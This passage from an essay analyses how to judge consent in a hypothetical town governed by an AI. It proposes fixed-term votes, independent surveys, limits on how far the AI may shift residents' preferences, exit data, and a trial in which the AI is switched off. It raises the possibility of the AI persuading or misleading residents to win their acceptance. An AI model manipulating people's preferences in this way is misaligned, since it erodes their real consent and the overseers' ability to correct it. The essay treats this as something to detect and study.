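The town could have asked for consent before the AI took over. The AI couldn't yet have influenced the residents, and they couldn't yet have adapted to it. But they would have known very little about life under it, and 15 of them would have voted against it for fear of blunders that never happened. Their children would have had no vote. Consent for a fixed term, perhaps five years, would reduce these problems because a mistake would last only until the next vote.

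People asked later can draw on what they have learned, but their answers also reflect adaptation and influence. An independent body could run the survey, tell residents how the AI had tried to persuade them, and compare them with people elsewhere. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how people's preferences change under an AI system with how they would have changed under some baseline, then limiting both the total difference and the difference at any one step.

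Suppose that over the same five years, objections to government by AI fell from 70% to 55% in similar towns that didn't have it. The town's figure fell by 60 percentage points, so its AI might account for 45 of them. A limit of 20 points on the change attributed to the AI would have given a warning long before then. But an AI that corrected residents' false beliefs would reach the limit just as quickly as one that misled them, so reaching it would only be a reason to investigate.

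If people are free to leave, we can watch whether they do instead of relying on what they say. But moving is expensive, and someone may stay for her mother or her job. Departures can also distort later surveys. If 60 of the 70 original objectors moved away and 60 admirers of the AI moved in, only 10 objectors would remain, even if nobody had changed their mind. And if a superintelligence governed everywhere, we couldn't learn anything from whether people left, because they would have nowhere else to go.

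We would learn more if the town switched the AI off, returned to an elected council for a year, and then voted by secret ballot. Elster suggests that preferences changed by learning usually last when people return to their old situation, while preferences changed by resignation tend to revert. If so, the 15 residents who learned that the AI was competent would still want it, but the 30 who had given up on having a say might start to want one again.

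Complaints might increase during the trial even if the AI governed well. In a study of American soldiers during the Second World War, those in services with better chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion. Elster suggests they may have stopped suppressing a wish that now seemed achievable, though they may also have expected too much. Status quo bias might also lead residents to favour the council by then, so one trial wouldn't settle the matter.

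The trial would be possible only if someone could switch the AI off, and fair only if the town had kept some people in practice, as the benefits office had.
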